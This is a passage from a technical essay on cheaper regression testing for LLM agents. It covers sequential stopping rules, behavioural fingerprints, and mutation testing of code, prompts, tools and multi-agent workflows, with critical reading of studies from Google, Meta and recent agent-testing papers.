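Yoon and colleagues tried this on 46 prompt templates, each used for a single question and answer without tools. They scored each test order by APFD, on a scale of 0 to 100, counting every failing input as a fault. The method averaged 53.5, compared with about 50 for a random order, a relative gain of 7%. On the best task, which asks where a series of steps leads, the score rose from 48 to 83. But the method did worse than random on 17 of the 46 tasks, including a logic puzzle where the score fell from 50 to 36, and a team can't tell in advance whether it will help or hurt.

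A variation that measures distance only from inputs that have passed worked slightly better. It lets the algorithm choose inputs close to one that failed and find similar failures. Yoon and colleagues argue that several similar failures help a developer see a pattern and correct the prompt.

The method looks for inputs that fail, whether or not they failed before the change, so it isn't designed to find regressions. Distance between texts is also a poor guide for the shop. A refund request on day 12 and one on day 41 can differ by a single number, so a compression program would treat them as near duplicates, although the agent should pay the first and refuse the second.

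Researchers who shorten public benchmarks choose a subset once and keep using it. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) describes one case in which running 60 of 296 coding tasks was enough to estimate an agent's overall success rate to within 0.8 percentage points, and cut the cost from $114 to $20. If the agent solves about half the tasks, an estimate from a random 60 would typically be off by four or five points, so this is a good result, though a single case may be due to luck. An accurate overall rate doesn't show which kinds of task got worse.

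*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the tasks that about half of all attempts pass, because these best separate strong agents from weak ones. This makes sense for ranking agents, but it would remove most of a regression suite, where the agent should already pass nearly every case. The shop's day-41 refund, which the agent handles correctly nine times out of ten, would be among the first cases cut. The paper also found that short benchmarks predict agents' rankings better than their scores, and it reserves full runs for monitoring drift and for major jumps in capability.

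A team can also choose cases by their past results. *GRASP* (2026) tests new written "skills" for an agent on equal numbers of tasks that the agent previously failed and passed. A skill must fix more tasks than it breaks and break no more than a fixed number. The comparison uses the old results instead of running the old version again, which favours the new skill. If the agent had an 80% chance of passing each task, a skill with no effect would seem to fix 80% of the tasks that had failed and break only 20% of those that had passed. Running the old version again on the same tasks would remove this advantage.

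### Stopping the trials early

A team can run fewer trials of each case instead of skipping cases. Bhardwaj adapts Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s. The team checks the evidence after every trial and stops once it is strong enough to reach a decision.

Suppose the shop wants to know whether a case still has a pass rate of 90% or has fallen to 80%. It keeps a running score that starts at zero. A pass is slightly more likely at 90%, so each one lowers the score by 0.118, the logarithm of 0.9/0.8. A failure is twice as likely at 80%, so each one raises the score by 0.693, the logarithm of 2. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the fall, the shop stops and passes the case when the score reaches −2.25, or fails it when the score reaches 2.89. Twenty passes or five failures in a row from the start are enough to stop.

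The paper's formula gives an average of about 54 trials whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, roughly half as many as a fixed test would need. (The paper's worked example gives 52 and 34, but the formula doesn't support the 34.) If the true rate is 85%, the results don't consistently favor either rate, and the average rises to about 80. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, likewise warns that the savings depend on how hard the comparison is.

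The survey also stresses that early stopping needs a rule designed for it. If the shop ran an ordinary significance test after every trial and stopped at the first significant result, each test would add another chance of a false alarm. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that even with a valid rule, the stopping point can vary from one run to the next, and that some methods assume independent trials. Wald's test also compares the new version with a fixed mark of 90%, so if the shop only estimated that mark from the old version, the test doesn't account for the error in the estimate.

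*EarlyEval* (2026) saves money within a trial by stopping the agent partway and predicting whether it would have succeeded. The predictions can use reference answers and other agents' earlier traces. This could help with long tasks, but a regression that appears only in the last step, such as paying the wrong amount, would be easy to miss.

### Comparing behaviour instead of results

A pass or a failure is very little information to get from a trial that may have cost several dollars. Bhardwaj therefore also turns each trace into a "behavioral fingerprint" of 14 numbers that describe which tools the agent used, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it recovered from errors and what the trial cost. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of two versions on all 14 numbers at once. If an edit changes how the agent works, this test may detect the change after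 far fewer trials than a comparison of pass rates would.

Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models on shopping, customer support and programming tasks. The main comparison used four of the models:

| Method | New trials per check | Reported detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 100 | 0% |
| Early stopping | 22 | 0% |
| Early stopping and fingerprints | 20 | 86% |
| All methods, including stored traces | 0 | 94% |

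The paper presents this as evidence that fingerprints detect what pass-or-fail tests miss. But every agent passed all of its trials, so the pass rate never fell. Bhardwaj had not introduced any regressions and leaves that for a later version of the work. The detection rate counts differences in behaviour, and the description of the experiment includes no deliberate change that could have caused them. If the compared fingerprints came from unchanged agents, the 86% would be a false-alarm rate.

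The perfect pass rate also explains the saving from early stopping. When every trial passes, the score falls by the same amount each time, so the test always stops at the same point, after the 22 trials shown in the table. An agent that sometimes fails would need more trials. The trials were also much simpler than the $5 to $15 runs that motivated the research. Their outputs averaged 106 to 561 tokens, depending on the model, and the whole experiment cost $227.

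The zero in the last row can't apply to a new version. Stored traces can show whether an old version broke a rule, at no extra cost, but by the paper's own theorem on stored traces, a new version has to run before anyone can compare it with the old one.

Bhardwaj also proposes cutting costs by running fewer trials of agents whose fingerprints vary little, starting each test from the results of earlier ones, and running most trials on a cheaper model that behaves similarly. In a worked example, these methods and the use of stored traces reduce the cost of a check from $750 to $11.10. Of 50 test cases, 35 need no new runs, and each of the other 15 gets four trials on the real model and 14 on the cheaper one.

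Four trials give almost no direct evidence about the pass rate. An agent that passes 90% of the time will pass all four in 66% of checks, and one whose pass rate has fallen to 80% will still do so in 41%. The claim that the cheap version is as reliable as the expensive one therefore depends on the fingerprints and the cheaper model. If the change under test is a new model, the shop has no reason to assume that the cheaper model still resembles the one the agent uses.

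### When different behaviour is no worse

Even a perfect detector of changed behaviour would not show whether the change affected an agent's success at its tasks. Chen and colleagues edited the prompts of four coding models to encourage or discourage writing new test files. The models started or stopped writing these files, as requested, on 37% to 93% of the tasks. The number of tasks each model solved, out of 500, differed by between 0 and 13, and none of these differences was statistically significant. However, three of the models used substantially different numbers of calls or tokens.

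A comparison of fingerprints would probably have flagged most of these edits. That would help a team that cares about cost, but a team that cares only about correct answers would have investigated an apparently harmless change. The experiment can't rule out a small loss in accuracy, though, because 13 tasks out of 500 is 2.6 percentage points, close to the drop that made Anthropic withdraw its length limit.

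Large changes in behaviour can also be improvements. Muse and colleagues measured how far each of their four changes moved the ten numbers that describe a trace. The second prompt edit, which replaced a strict text format for commands with ordinary tool calls, moved them further than either model change and raised the share of tasks solved from 37.8% to 62.4%.

The opposite mistake, missing a real failure, is more dangerous. If the shop's agent starts to refund $800 for an $80 speaker, it still looks up the order, calls the payment tool and sends a reply. The trace has the same steps and tools and almost the same length, so its fingerprint barely changes, and only a grader that checks the amount will detect the error.

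Changes in behaviour are more useful for deciding which test cases should get extra trials. Suppose the shop has 200 cases that each pass 98% of the time. After a prompt edit, it could run every case three times, then give 20 more trials to any case that fails at least once or in which the agent behaves very differently. If nothing has regressed, about 12 cases will fail at least once by chance, so the check will take about 840 trials, plus any added because of changes in behaviour. At 80 cents each, 840 trials cost $672. Running every case 215 times would take 43,000 trials and cost $34,400.

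This would catch most large regressions. A case whose pass rate falls to 50% has a 13% chance of passing the first three trials. But a case that falls to 80% has a 51% chance of passing them, so the shop would still need longer runs before a release. It should also run the full number of trials after every edit for the day-41 refund and other cases where a failure is serious, whatever the results of the first three.

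## Measuring a test suite by planting faults in software

Choosing which tests to run helps only if those tests would fail when something breaks. If a suite passes after every change, the software may work, or the tests may check too little. Programmers can find out which by deliberately breaking copies of the software and running the suite on them, a method called mutation testing. Chawla and Koul did this with their 192 faulty guards.

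### Running a line is not the same as checking it

Many teams judge a suite by its line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. Low coverage is a clear warning, because no test can detect a mistake in a line that never runs, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that the tests catch mistakes. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a function that creates an empty buffer, copies some data into it and returns it. A test that calls the function and ignores the result runs every line, so coverage is 100%, but the test still passes if somebody deletes the line that copies the data.

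A test with a proper check can also run a faulty line without the input that exposes the fault. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 real bugs from five open-source Java programs, along with the tests that developers wrote to expose them. Of 480 such tests, 258 did not increase coverage, so a developer who looked only at coverage would have had no reason to write them.

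### Three mutants of a refund function

Suppose the shop's refund function looks like this:

```
def refund(price, days):
    if days <= 30:
        return price
    else:
        return 0
```

Suppose also that the suite has only two tests, both with a price of 80. The "day 12" test expects 80, and the "day 41" test expects 0. Together they run every line.

A mutation tool makes the mutants by following fixed rules called mutation operators, such as "replace one comparison with another" or "delete a statement". It then runs the suite on each of them:

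| Mutant | Change | Day 12 | Day 41 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `<=` becomes `>` | Fails | Fails | Caught |
| B | `return 0` becomes `return price` | Passes | Fails | Caught |
| C | `<=` becomes `<` | Passes | Passes | Survives |

The tests catch (programmers usually say "kill") two of the three mutants, so the mutation score is 67%. If the programmer removed the expected results from both tests, coverage would stay at 100% but the mutation score would drop to zero.

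Mutant C also shows which test is missing. It differs from the original only on day 30, so the programmer adds the "last day" test. The original passes it, mutant C fails it, and the score rises to 100%. Mutant C contains the same mistake that the colleague made while tidying the code.

The 100% score applies only to these three mutants. If the tool also changes 30 to 31, the new mutant survives, because none of the tests uses day 31. The "one day late" test would catch it. A score therefore depends on the operators as well as the tests, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same set of operators.

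### Mutants that behave like the original

Suppose the shop limits refunds to $500 with the rule "if the price is more than 500, set it to 500", and a tool changes "more than 500" to "500 or more". The two versions take different paths only when the price is exactly 500. The mutant then leaves it at 500, so no test can distinguish the two versions.

Programmers call this an equivalent mutant, and the mutation score is supposed to leave it out. If the tool counts it, a suite that catches the other three mutants will score 75% instead of 100%. A programmer might also waste time looking for a test that cannot exist.

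Tools can recognize some equivalent mutants. Google's system, for example, doesn't delete code that only looks up stored results, because without it the program would give the same answers more slowly. But no procedure can recognize every equivalent mutant. Suppose the first line of a function runs another program, Q, and ignores its output, and the second line returns the price. A mutant that deletes the first line gives the same result as the original if Q eventually stops, but not if Q runs forever, because then the original never returns anything. A procedure that could recognize every equivalent mutant could therefore determine whether any program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

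Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, say that equivalent mutants usually make up 10% to 15% of the mutants that rule-based tools generate. At that rate, a suite that catches every detectable mutant would score only 85% to 90% until someone removed the equivalent ones by hand.

### Two assumptions from 1978

Real bugs are often larger than a changed comparison. In *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978), DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward made two assumptions that would allow testers to work with small faults anyway:

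- **Programmers write nearly correct programs.** Testers can then concentrate on faulty programs that differ only slightly from the right one.
- **Tests that catch simple faults also catch most complex ones.** This is the coupling effect. A program with 1,000 possible small changes has about 500,000 possible pairs of changes and 166 million sets of three, so testers could not try all the combinations.

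The coupling effect is a claim about what usually happens. Two faults can cancel out on every input in the suite and still cause a failure on some other input.

The assumption about programmers is only roughly true. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) cites research which found that a typical real bug involves more code changes than a mutant and is rarely equivalent to one. Mutation testing therefore depends heavily on the coupling effect, which researchers can check against real bugs.

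### Do mutants stand in for real bugs?

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, concluded that generated mutants resemble real faults, while hand-planted faults seem harder to detect than real ones. But their real faults all came from one program of about 5,900 lines, and a later team using the same program found only a weak relationship.

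Just and colleagues, who had a much larger collection, compared two suites for each of their 480 tests. The suites differed only in that test, so one exposed the bug and the other didn't. If mutants resemble real bugs, the suite that exposes the bug should also catch more mutants. It did in 362 of the 480 comparisons, but it had higher coverage in only 222. For 73% of the bugs, a test that exposed the bug also caught at least one mutant that the suite without that test had missed.

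The other 95 bugs had no such mutant. Better operators, such as one that swaps two arguments in a function call, would have helped for 32 of them. No obvious operator would have worked for the remaining 63, mostly because the programmer had used the wrong algorithm.

Even when a new test exposed a real bug, the mutation score rose so little that a developer watching it would hardly notice. Those tests that added no coverage caught two extra mutants on average. With about 640 mutants per bug in the experiment, that would raise the score by roughly 0.3 percentage points.

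In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) object that Just and colleagues did not control for suite size. A larger suite tends to catch more mutants and more real bugs because it has more tests, so both counts would rise together even if mutants had little to do with real bugs.

To test this, Papadakis and colleagues used 299 real bugs in Java and C programs. For each bug, they drew 10,000 suites of random sizes from a large pool of tests. The correlation between a suite's mutation score and whether it found the bug was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When they compared only suites of the same size, the correlation fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

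However, suites with very high scores did find more bugs. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top-scoring 10% of suites of a given size with random suites of the same size. For 197 of the 299 bugs, the top suites were significantly more likely to find the bug. The average gain for these bugs was 11 percentage points in the Java programs and 46 points in the C programs.

The weak correlations and the large gains can both be true because very few mutants are relevant to a particular bug. Only about 1% of the mutants behaved at least moderately like the bug under study, but half of the bugs had at least one mutant that behaved almost exactly like them. The total score mostly counts irrelevant mutants, but a single surviving mutant may reveal a missing test, so mutants are more useful for suggesting new tests than for grading a suite.

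Comparing only suites of equal size also hides part of the benefit of writing tests for surviving mutants. When the shop's programmer added the "last day" test, the suite became both larger and better. The experiment shows that a mutation score is little help in predicting whether a suite will catch a particular bug once the number of tests is known, but writing tests for surviving mutants may still be worthwhile.

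### Tests written by language models

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the comparison with tests written by language models. Eleven models wrote 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. In one part of the study, the models saw the corrected version of each method, and a bug counted as found if at least one test passed on that version and failed on the buggy one. This imitates regression testing well because the tests start from code that works.

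The comparison had 13 entries because some models ran both with and without extended reasoning. Models whose tests had higher mutation scores also found more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. With only ten tests per method, the correlation was 0.83, and with three or five it was about 0.70. Among suites by the same model, the correlation was weak. A team could therefore use mutation scores to choose a model for writing regression tests, but the scores would not help much in judging which of that model's suites are good.

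Suite size mattered less here than in the study by Papadakis and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues think this is because each model wrote a suite for one method and chose how many tests to include. Papadakis and colleagues drew tests at random from large pools, so a bigger suite was almost certain to do better.

Thirteen entries is a small sample. Branch coverage, the share of the possible outcomes of the code's conditions that the tests trigger, takes less work to measure and also had a correlation of 0.86 with bugs found. When Zhao and colleagues counted only the mutants in code that the tests ran, the mutation score's correlation fell to 0.49 and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the original correlation may therefore reflect how much code the tests ran.

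In the study, the models also wrote tests from the buggy versions. Mutation testing doesn't work here because it requires a suite that passes on the starting code. A test that exposes an existing bug fails on that code, so the researchers would have had to leave out the most useful tests. Coverage also poorly predicted which tests would find the bug.

Models sometimes wrote tests that treated a bug as intended behaviour. One Java method for comparing two pieces of text wrongly treated identical texts as different if the program stored them in different formats. A model given this method wrote a test that required the wrong answer.

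The same thing could happen at the shop if a model read the code after the colleague's mistake and wrote a test that expects no refund on day 30. This test would catch a mutant that restores the correct comparison, so it would raise the mutation score even though it expects the wrong behavior. A mutation score measures how well the tests detect changes in the program's current behavior, whether or not that behavior is correct.

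### Mutants in code review at Google

Google uses mutation testing without computing a score. Petrović and colleagues explain that a score for about two billion lines of code would be too expensive to calculate and wouldn't tell developers what to do next. The company instead shows developers a few surviving mutants when they send a change for review:

1. The system finds the changed lines that existing tests run. It leaves out untested lines because the coverage report already points to them.
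2. It skips code that developers rarely want to test, such as logging.
3. It makes at most one mutant on each remaining line. It prefers operators whose mutants survived and were useful in similar code.
4. It runs the tests that cover each mutated line.
5. It shows some of the surviving mutants as comments on the change, up to an average of seven per file. Reviewers can click "Please fix" to request a test, and developers can click "Not useful".

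The second step was essential. At first, developers judged 85% of the mutants to be unproductive, even though tests could have caught many of them. One such mutant changes the initial capacity of a list from 64 to 16. A test could check the capacity, but it would fail whenever somebody made a harmless adjustment. Google used the developers' feedback to write more than 100 rules about which code to skip, and the share of productive mutants rose from 15% to 89%.

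The restrictions also make the number of mutants manageable. In a sample of 5,000 changes, making every possible mutant would have produced a median of 820 per change. Limiting the system to one per line reduced this to 77, and skipping unsuitable code reduced it to 7.

Petrović and colleagues evaluated the system on almost 17 million mutants from about 760,000 changes. Existing tests caught 87.5% of the mutants, and developers saw about 2 million of the survivors. They clicked a feedback link on only 66,798 of these, or about 3%, so the 89% may be too optimistic if developers silently ignored many mutants they found useless.

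In a separate study of 14.7 million mutants over six years, Petrović and colleagues examined whether mutation testing changes how developers write tests. They compared files in projects that used mutation testing with a random sample of changes from projects that used only coverage. For each change to a file, they counted how often developers had already seen mutants in that file (or coverage results, in the comparison group) and how many separate places in the test code the change edited.

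The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more test code they edited, with a rank correlation of 0.9, compared with −0.24 in the coverage group. The 0.9 is for averages over many files, so edits to a particular file can't necessarily be predicted this well. New mutants were also less likely to survive in files where developers had seen many before, which suggests that the tests had become stronger, in addition to there being more of them.

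Projects in the study chose whether to use mutation testing rather than being randomly assigned, so the teams that used it may already have cared more about tests. Petrović and colleagues checked and rejected several other explanations, including larger changes and attempts to raise coverage. But they couldn't rule out every difference between the projects, such as a team's growing interest in testing.

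In the same study, Petrović and colleagues tried to estimate how many real bugs the mutants could have prevented. They took 1,502 high-priority bugs and made mutants on the lines that developers later changed to fix them. For 1,043 of the bugs, or about 70%, the buggy version's tests missed at least one mutant that the fixed version's tests caught. They conclude that Google's system would have reported such a mutant when the bug was introduced, and that seeing it could have led the developer to write a test that prevented the bug.

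This probably overstates how many bugs the system would prevent. Half of the fixes affected more than 46 lines, so the mutant could be in code that had little to do with the bug. The developer would also have to see that mutant among the few displayed and then write a test with an input that reveals the bug. A test for mutant C has to use day 30, but many inputs can catch other mutants without revealing the bug.

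For the remaining 459 bugs, no mutant met the condition. Petrović and colleagues inspected 50 of these and found 23 for which no suitable mutation operator exists, including mistakes in configuration and in higher-level specifications. Mutation testing can help developers check whether they implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the right one.

### Planting a particular kind of fault at Meta

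Google's operators make the same general kinds of mistake in all code. Foster and colleagues describe a system at Meta that plants faults of a kind that engineers describe in words. They tried it on privacy bugs between late October and the end of December 2024, using the language model Llama 3.1 70B:

1. The model reads some code, its existing tests and an example of an earlier privacy bug. It writes a version of the code with a similar bug.
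2. The system discards the mutant if it doesn't compile or if an existing test catches it.
3. The model judges whether the mutant behaves like the original, and the system discards it if so.
4. The model writes a new test. The system keeps the test only if it passes consistently on the original code and fails on the mutant.
5. An engineer reviews the test.

Foster and colleagues applied the system to 10,795 classes, which are units of code, from Meta's apps and devices:

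| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Mutants the model wrote | 31,677 |
| Mutants that compiled and survived the existing tests | 9,095 |
| Mutants the system judged different from the original | 4,660 |
| New tests that caught a mutant | 571 |

Of the 571 tests, 277 added no line coverage, but each of these caught a fault that no existing test could catch. A tool that kept only tests that increased coverage would have thrown all 277 away.

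The model sometimes failed to plant a bug. A quarter of the 9,095 surviving mutants were exact copies of the original. In others, the model had only added a comment describing a bug that wasn't in the code. These comments could mislead the model when it judged whether a mutant was equivalent to the original. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, it recognized only 47% of the equivalent mutants. After they added a simple program to remove new comments and exact copies, the combined system recognized 96%, and it was right 95% of the time when it called a mutant equivalent.

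An equivalent mutant that gets through uses some of Meta's computing time but doesn't waste an engineer's time. No test can pass on the original code and fail on an equivalent mutant, so the system never produces a test for an engineer to review.

Engineers working on WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the new tests and accepted 73%. They also rated 175 tests for relevance to privacy and judged 36% definitely or possibly relevant. They accepted many of the others because they covered new code or checked an unusual case. The acceptance rate was 90% at Messenger but 56% at WhatsApp, although the WhatsApp engineers rated slightly more of their tests as relevant. Foster and colleagues suspect a difference in team culture, so the overall 73% may depend a good deal on who reviewed the tests.

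Meta also had an older tool that used a language model to write tests for code that no test had run. It produced tests for 32% of the classes, compared with 5.3% for the new system, but its tests caught only 2.4% of the planted privacy faults, compared with 15%. The new system had an advantage in catching these faults because it wrote its tests to target them. The trial lasted about two months, and Foster and colleagues do not report whether any of the new tests later caught a real privacy bug.

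## Can planted faults measure a test suite for an agent?

Mutation testing relies on a program behaving the same way each time it runs, so that if a test passes on the original and fails on the mutant, the planted fault must be the cause. An agent's harness meets this condition whenever a test replaces the model with prepared replies. But testing a change to the prompt or the model requires running the real model, and then a test can fail even when no fault has been planted.

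### Faults in the harness

Suppose the shop's harness holds back a payment if the order is late and no manager has approved the refund. A mutation tool changes "and" to "or", so the harness also holds back an ordinary day-12 refund that no manager has approved. A test in which a mock model requests that refund will catch the mutant in one run.

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how well developers test such code in ten popular open-source agents, including OpenHands, Browser Use and OpenClaw. The study focused on the part of the harness that depends on what the model returns. Its analysis program marks every statement that calls a model, then every statement that uses the result or runs only because of it, and continues until it finds no more. At the shop, it would mark the approval check but not the code that connects to the order database.

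In an average agent, this code made up 22% of the lines and 32% of the branches. Existing tests ran only 44% of those lines. Using standard mutation tools, the researchers found an average mutation score of 33.6%, ranging from 3.6% for the research agent RD-Agent to 70.9% for the coding agent Kimi Code. About 38% of the mutants were in code that no test ran. Another 26% survived although a test ran them, so the tests caught little more than half of the mutants they ran.

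These scores are slightly too low because they include equivalent mutants. Excluding those, which usually make up 10% to 15% of all mutants, would raise the average to between 37% and 40%.

All ten projects use mock models, but Xiong and colleagues think Kimi Code does better because its developers wrote reusable helpers that produce valid model replies and whole scripted conversations. A reply often passes through several components, each expecting certain fields and a certain order of events, so a carelessly written mock never reaches the deeper code. They contrast this with OpenClaw, whose developers assemble mocks in a more ad hoc way, but OpenClaw had the third-highest mutation score of the ten, so the comparison is weak evidence.

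The researchers also sampled 700 conditions in the model-dependent code. Tests tried every outcome for half of the conditions that enforce a policy, but for only 18% of those that handle error recovery and 14% of those that coordinate agents and steps. The shop's approval check enforces a policy, so it is the kind of code that developers test best. They are more likely to neglect the code that retries a failed payment, where a bug could pay a refund twice.

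To fill these gaps, Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for model-dependent code that existing tests don't run. The model is instructed to respect the "contracts" between components (the data, state and order of events that each one requires) and can look up the relevant definitions. HarnessTester raised every agent's mutation score, and its average gain was 70% larger than the best rival tool's. But on OpenClaw, it caught only 185 more of 46,967 mutants.

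The researchers then tried HarnessTester on 250 real bugs that existing tests had missed and developers later fixed. Each tool received the location of the bug, but not its description or the fix. Even with the locations, HarnessTester's tests detected 43 of the bugs and missed the other 83%. The best rival detected 2, and a version of HarnessTester without the help on contracts detected 15. Another seven of HarnessTester's tests looked like detections but were false alarms.

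On current versions of the agents, HarnessTester found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. Developers had confirmed 69 of these when the paper appeared. Generating the tests cost $82, or about 67 cents per bug, excluding the time people spent inspecting failures. One bug was in Browser Use, which masks passwords and keys before saving a record of what the agent did, but failed to mask those in a list inside another list.

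These results make a good case for testing the harness, but they don't show that a team needs mutants to do it. HarnessTester uses coverage to choose what to test, and the researchers used mutants only to measure the result.

Tests with a mock model also cannot reveal bad decisions by the real model. The shop's tests could catch every mutant in the harness even if the agent promised a refund to every customer who told a sad story.

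### Faults in the prompt, tools, model and context

To measure tests of those decisions, Bhardwaj proposes planting faults in the rest of the agent. *AgentAssay* has 12 mutation operators in four classes:

| Part of the agent | Planted changes |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Replace a word with a synonym; reorder the instructions; add irrelevant text; delete an instruction |
| Tools | Remove a tool; reorder the list of tools; put misleading information in a tool's description |
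| Model | Swap in a similar model; go back to an older or weaker one |
| Context | Cut the input short; add irrelevant documents; reorder the documents |

The usual rule, that a mutant is caught if at least one test fails, is useless here, because the shop's suite of 200 cases would nearly always "catch" an exact copy of the agent. Bhardwaj instead runs each case repeatedly and counts a mutant as caught if any of these things happens on at least one case:

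- The verdict (pass, fail or inconclusive) differs from the original agent's.
- The pass rate differs by at least a chosen minimum, and the difference is statistically significant.
- The outputs or traces differ significantly in some other way, for example because the agent now uses different tools.

This rule still produces too many false catches. Suppose the threshold for a pass is 85%, and the agent has a 90% chance of passing each trial. In 200 trials, it needs at least 180 passes for a verdict of "pass", which happens about 56% of the time. Otherwise the verdict is usually "inconclusive". Two rounds of trials on the same unchanged agent will end in different verdicts about half the time. Bhardwaj's commentary describes a flip between pass and fail, which would be much rarer, but the formal definition covers any change of verdict. Comparing traces on many cases adds more false catches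 unless the team corrects for the number of comparisons.

The shop could measure this problem by hiding some exact copies of the agent among the mutants. If its suite "catches" 30% of the copies, a mutation score of 60% considerably overstates how well the suite detects planted faults.

The method for removing equivalent mutants can inflate the score too. Bhardwaj presumes that a mutant is equivalent if a set number of trials on a set number of cases shows no significant difference. If the team takes those cases from the suite it is measuring, every mutant the suite misses may drop out of the calculation, leaving a score of 100%. The team therefore needs to judge equivalence on cases from outside the suite. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the method can mistake subtle faults for equivalent mutants.

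*AgentAssay*'s experiments included 750 trials labelled "mutation analysis", but the paper reports only their token counts, costs and response times. It doesn't report how many mutants the tests caught or missed, so there is no evidence yet that we can use these operators to tell a good suite from a bad one.

### Nine passes against seven

Suppose the shop deletes the 30-day rule from the prompt and reruns the day-41 case. The original agent passes 9 of 10 trials and the mutant passes 7, so the test appears to have caught the deletion.

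Four of the 20 trials failed. If the deletion made no difference, any four of the 20 were equally likely to be the ones that failed. There are 4,845 ways to choose four trials, and in 1,410 of them the mutant has at least three of the failures. Chance alone would therefore produce a result at least this bad for the mutant 29% of the time. This calculation is a one-sided Fisher's exact test, and its p-value of 0.29 is far above the usual limit of 0.05. The shop hasn't shown whether the test catches the mutant or misses it.

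If the original passes nine of its ten trials, the difference is significant only if the mutant passes four or fewer of its ten. If the true pass rates are 90% and 70%, the shop needs about 65 trials of each version for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Running 100 mutants on 50 cases would then take 325,000 trials, or $260,000 at 80 cents each. Bhardwaj suggests using only the most effective 30% of the operators and stopping trials early, which would cut the cost by 85%, to $39,000. But nobody has established which operators those are.

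Planting one severe fault and running only the case that should catch it takes far fewer trials. If deleting the rule raises the failure rate from one in ten to eight in ten, ten trials of each version are enough to show the difference (p = 0.003). The shop learns whether the day-41 test works, but it doesn't get a score for its whole suite.

### Mutants of agents that work together

*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) applies mutation testing to ten systems of agents that pass requests to one another. The study tested 1,084 mutants in 29,601 agent runs, using GPT-4.1-mini. The mutants, for example, remove a handoff between agents, give an agent the wrong tool, or clear its instructions. Each test runs three times on each version, and it catches a mutant if at least two of the mutant's three runs differ from the original's usual behavior.

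They compared three small suites, meant to imitate common practice, with a full suite that tests every agent, permitted tool, handoff and restriction. The small suites did much better on some faults than on others:

| Planted fault | Mutants with a visible effect | Share of these caught by the small suites |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an agent's access to a tool | 62 of 63 | 71% to 100% |
| Remove a handoff | 39 of 40 | 56% to 77% |
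| Swap two agents' instructions | 43 of 47 | 44% to 63% |
| Clear an agent's instructions | 37 of 47 | 27% to 38% |
| Remove a restriction on a tool | 100 of 126 | 19% to 28% |

The full suite caught 100% of every kind, but only because the researchers left out any mutant that it didn't notice.

The low scores for removed restrictions are less alarming because the tool stayed blocked anyway in this set-up. Another 177 mutants let an agent make a call that the original forbade, and the small suites observed a forbidden call in only 40% to 56% of them. An agent that receives only requests for its own job is unlikely to call a forbidden tool. If the shop adds an agent that tracks parcels, it should include a test in which a customer asks that agent for a refund.

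In this study, a mutant counts as "caught" if it behaves differently from the original agent, even if it reaches the right answer by another route and a grader would have passed it. Some differences will also be due to chance. If an agent takes its usual route in 90% of runs, an unchanged copy would count as different about 5% of the time on each test. The scores therefore measure how often the tests reach behaviour that has changed, which is a lower standard than detecting a fault.

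(Much of the other work that plants faults in agents has a different aim. The systems that *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) lists mostly test whether an agent copes with faults or help to trace what went wrong.)

### Do deleted instructions resemble real failures?

Mutation testing relies on two assumptions from 1978, one of which is that programmers write nearly correct programs. Some faulty prompts fit this assumption well, such as one that lost an important line when somebody shortened it, or one that never included a rule the team wanted the agent to follow.

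No deletion from the shop's prompt reproduces the day-41 refund failure, because the prompt contained the rule and the agent still broke it in about one trial in ten. Deletion is also a poor match for the length limit that hurt Claude Code, since that harm came from adding a sensible-looking line.

Bhardwaj uses the other assumption, the coupling effect between simple and complex faults, to prove that a suite with mutation score τ will detect a regression of size δ with a probability of at least

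τ × (1 − e^(−δ/δ₀))

where δ₀ depends on the average effect of a single mutation. If the score is 80% and the regression is as large as δ₀, the formula promises at least a 51% chance of detection. But nobody has measured δ₀ for an agent, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that no large study has tested the coupling effect for agents.

Prompts often repeat themselves, which gives some reason to doubt it. Suppose the shop's prompt states the 30-day limit in the refund policy and again in a reminder at the end. Deleting either line may not change the agent's behavior, but deleting both removes the rule. The two single deletions would then be excluded from the mutation score as equivalent, so a perfect score would be no evidence that the suite can detect the double deletion.

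No published study seems to have compared prompt mutants with real agent failures, as Just and colleagues did with code mutants and real bugs. This is a serious gap because earlier research cited in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) suggests that code mutants are more effective when they are close to real bugs. One obstacle is a shortage of real failures. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agent failures, uses planted faults because the labelled real failures it needs "do not exist at scale". Its checklist rates the realism of one set of faults as "undetermined".

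The closest evidence comes from collections of failed runs that researchers use to test tools for finding errors. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined runs in which researchers had planted an error by adding an instruction to the model's prompt at one step. For two agent systems, a simple word-based classifier found the faulty step in at least 95% of runs. It read each step's reasoning separately and couldn't compare steps for contradictions, so it must have detected the planted errors from something in the wording.

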